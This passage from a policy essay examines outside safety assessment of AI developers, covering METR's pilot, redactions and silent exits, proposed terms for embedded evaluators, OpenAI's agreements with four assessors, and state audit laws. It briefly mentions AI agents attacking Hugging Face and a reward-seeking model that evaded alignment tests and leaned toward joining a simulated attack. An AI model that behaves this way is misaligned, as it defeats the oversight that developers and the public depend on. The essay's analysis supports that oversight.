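An AI evaluator who depends on developers' fees could face the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

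Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing fees, but they still depend on developers, who decide whether they can come back. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and its judgement calls along the way, such as setting a relatively high bar for which redactions to contest. It later acknowledged that the same need affected its work on the Hugging Face investigation.

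METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. This is the least worrying of its admissions, because a careful evaluator would leave out such claims about anyone. Readers lost more because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A customer or a legislator would like to know which of the four had the weakest safeguards, and naming that company would have given it a strong reason to improve them. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it discloses contradicts them, but the report may make the four companies look more alike than they were.

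### Redaction and silent exit

METR noted a redaction in the public report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Several details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. This left readers with less evidence to check the conclusions, though it did not necessarily change any of them, since METR had seen the full evidence.

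Redaction can also bias the published evidence, because a developer can choose when to waive its own confidentiality. Suppose an evaluator has ten confidential pieces of evidence, five reassuring and five worrying. The developer could release the reassuring five and withhold the rest, and each refusal would be legitimate on its own. If the evaluator still reached a worrying conclusion, readers would see only the evidence against it.

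Letting companies leave an exercise without public notice can distort the picture of a whole industry. Suppose ten companies join and five have a serious weakness. If three of those five leave after reading their private reports, the public report covers seven companies, two of which have the weakness. Readers would put the rate at 29% when it was 50%, and they could not correct for the departures because they would not know about them. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company joined METR's pilot and left.

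The four rival companies might not have agreed to try something new without this option, and METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A later version could let companies leave but have the evaluator publish that they had left. Fewer companies might then join, although a refusal to join would at least be visible.

### Whom evaluators may warn

An evaluator may find something dangerous that the contract forbids it to publish. The outcome then depends on whom it can tell, and Charnock and colleagues list four possibilities: nobody in particular, a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body. If the evaluator can go only to the manager whose work it is criticising, the finding may never reach anyone who would act on it.

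Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a better arrangement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes any disagreement about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive its findings without redactions, so OpenAI's managers can't hide a finding from the committee by calling it confidential. However, Transluce's list of terms doesn't mention any government body, so if the committee ignored a warning, the terms would give Transluce no higher body to take it to.

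### Seven questions about embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues break the design of such an assessment into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can reach, alignment of models | At least all three |
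| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When do they come? | When the developer likes, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Always present, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance |
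| What becomes public? | Anything from no information to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Whom can they alert? | Anyone from nobody to a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body for the worst unresolved cases |

Under these proposals, a developer must give the evaluators a specific reason for refusing a request for information. It may redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluators say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions. The developer then publishes its own report on which recommendations it will adopt. METR has already examined how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents, so part of this programme has been tried.

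The case for outside access is particularly strong for alignment assessments, because developers' own tests can miss serious problems. Charnock and colleagues describe "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking model at Anthropic. The company's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in the model, but it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders with the same tools might also have missed this, but they would have had less reason to trust the existing tests.

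The preference for continuous assessment comes from how fast the models change. An assessment from March may no longer describe the company in May. But evaluators who are always present also have an ongoing relationship to protect, and even a pilot that looked at one month affected METR's judgement calls. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this problem, but also some of the familiarity that makes embedding useful.

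### Secrets, lawsuits and staff time

Developers' main objection is the risk to trade secrets, some of which evaluators could overhear by accident. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote testing is also risky because the developer has to expose access credentials over the internet, and attackers often break in with stolen credentials. On site, the developer can supply the computers and log what evaluators do. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work this way, with read-only access to a bank's systems from a lockable room.

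The paper also suggests a period during which evaluators may not work for a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Under such a rule, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival.

These answers are good, but some of the proposed precautions would limit what evaluators can discover. Charnock and colleagues hope that embedded evaluators will find problems nobody thought to ask about. Evaluators who are supervised and kept physically away from work outside the assessment will overhear less, which makes such discoveries less likely.

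The legal objection is harder to answer. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A developer that invites evaluators in may similarly create documents that someone can later use against it. As Charnock and colleagues recognise, a voluntary system can therefore leave the companies that take part at greater legal risk than those that don't. One possible remedy they mention is a clause that lets a developer withdraw before publication. That would bring back the problem of silent exits, unless the evaluators could announce the withdrawal.

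Assessments also take staff time from both developers and evaluators. The burden may be heavier for evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and they may have to take people away from testing models before release. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the burdens substantially. They do not quantify either, but avoiding one incident could save enough to fund a good deal of assessment. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

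### From the pledges to OpenAI's agreements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said after the summer's incidents that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise use. For a problem such as a badly designed training process, a long delay mostly protects the company's reputation.

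On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints and training records |
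| Goodfire | What models' internal activity reveals during training | Embedded researchers, using Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

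The four agreements give outsiders more than they had before. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and looks for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and will report which requests OpenAI granted. OpenAI pays it no fee, only the cost of computing power, equipment and a place to work. Both sides plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

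Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention that commitment.

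Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy than to oversight. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the other three are better sources for an independent verdict.

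### What the assessors may publish

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about that model, which will go to the Safety and Security Committee instead. This restriction covers the models that matter most for risks inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used such a model, so under this rule the investigators could have published almost nothing about the model most involved.

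Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI knew about a flaw in training for a month before fixing it. Apollo could look for records that confirm this, or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If it could get neither, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers can be wrong and a formal statement commits the company to an answer. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm information it had not planned to disclose.

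Employees also can't easily approach Apollo in private. According to NPR, when someone outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but this may do little to reassure an employee who wants to report a problem that managers would rather keep quiet.

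The best protection for readers is Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This right can't replace missing evidence, but it lets Apollo publicly contradict a developer that presents a narrow assessment as a broad one.

Apollo used its freedom to speak in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company intended to give. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision during the talks. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for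 a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests that more may follow, and outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the agreement. But if Meinke is right, most of the assessment is impossible. Apollo was to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests did not bring it out, that models had not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence from part of one model's training might support the first claim for that model, but it can't show what models did in internal use.

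### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

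The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was making up its policies for this unprecedented work as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

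Wang's case was unrelated to evaluators. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A company can have a real interest in controlling what its staff tell outsiders, and an employee can break an unclear rule in good faith. Neither side has published enough for anyone else to decide whether that happened here. Whoever was right, other employees who see METR's main contact lose his job over his dealings with METR have a reason to say less to the next evaluator, and the evaluator will not know what information it is missing.

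Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreements partly do this, since employees on the approved list at least know they may talk. Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to honour Altman's pledge. When the terms came out, Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise".

### What the law requires

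All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Laws have begun to require some outside scrutiny, though they mostly leave the developer to arrange it.

| Rules | Outside check | Who chooses and pays for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent external evaluators test models | The developer has to arrange it, so it makes the choice and bears any fee |
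| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of compliance, from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor |
| California SB 53 | None | No auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | None | No auditor |

Signing the EU Code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The Illinois audit instead checks whether a large developer complies with the law, which requires it, among other things, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass with a weak framework.

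Illinois's law is the first in any US state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It lets developers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's old system did. The state could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, as the successful trial in Gujarat did, but it would have few to choose from because so few organisations can audit an AI company.

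California and New York rely on what developers report. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires these reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

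A short deadline helps only once the developer has noticed the incident. OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. California's summaries cover risks before they turn into incidents, but they are based on the developer's own assessment, so they will leave out anything the developer missed.

### Levels of assurance

An "independent audit" can range from an afternoon with a company's documents to a month inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would make this difference visible. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models and say the leading companies should soon reach level 2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company.

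The arrangements of 2026 meet different parts of that description. METR's report on four companies was broad and drew on internal models, which fits level 2, but METR still depended heavily on what the companies told it. OpenAI's new agreements could give assessors much deeper access to particular training runs or tests, which would reduce their need to take the company's word, but each agreement covers only a small part of what the company does. A developer could advertise either kind of arrangement as a major advance without having reached level 2.

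An assurance level also needs to expire. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the assumptions behind its findings, and they want the findings to lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. A developer that released models as often as OpenAI has recently could replace its best model three or four times between one Illinois audit and the next.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient, even if the developer still paid for the audit.
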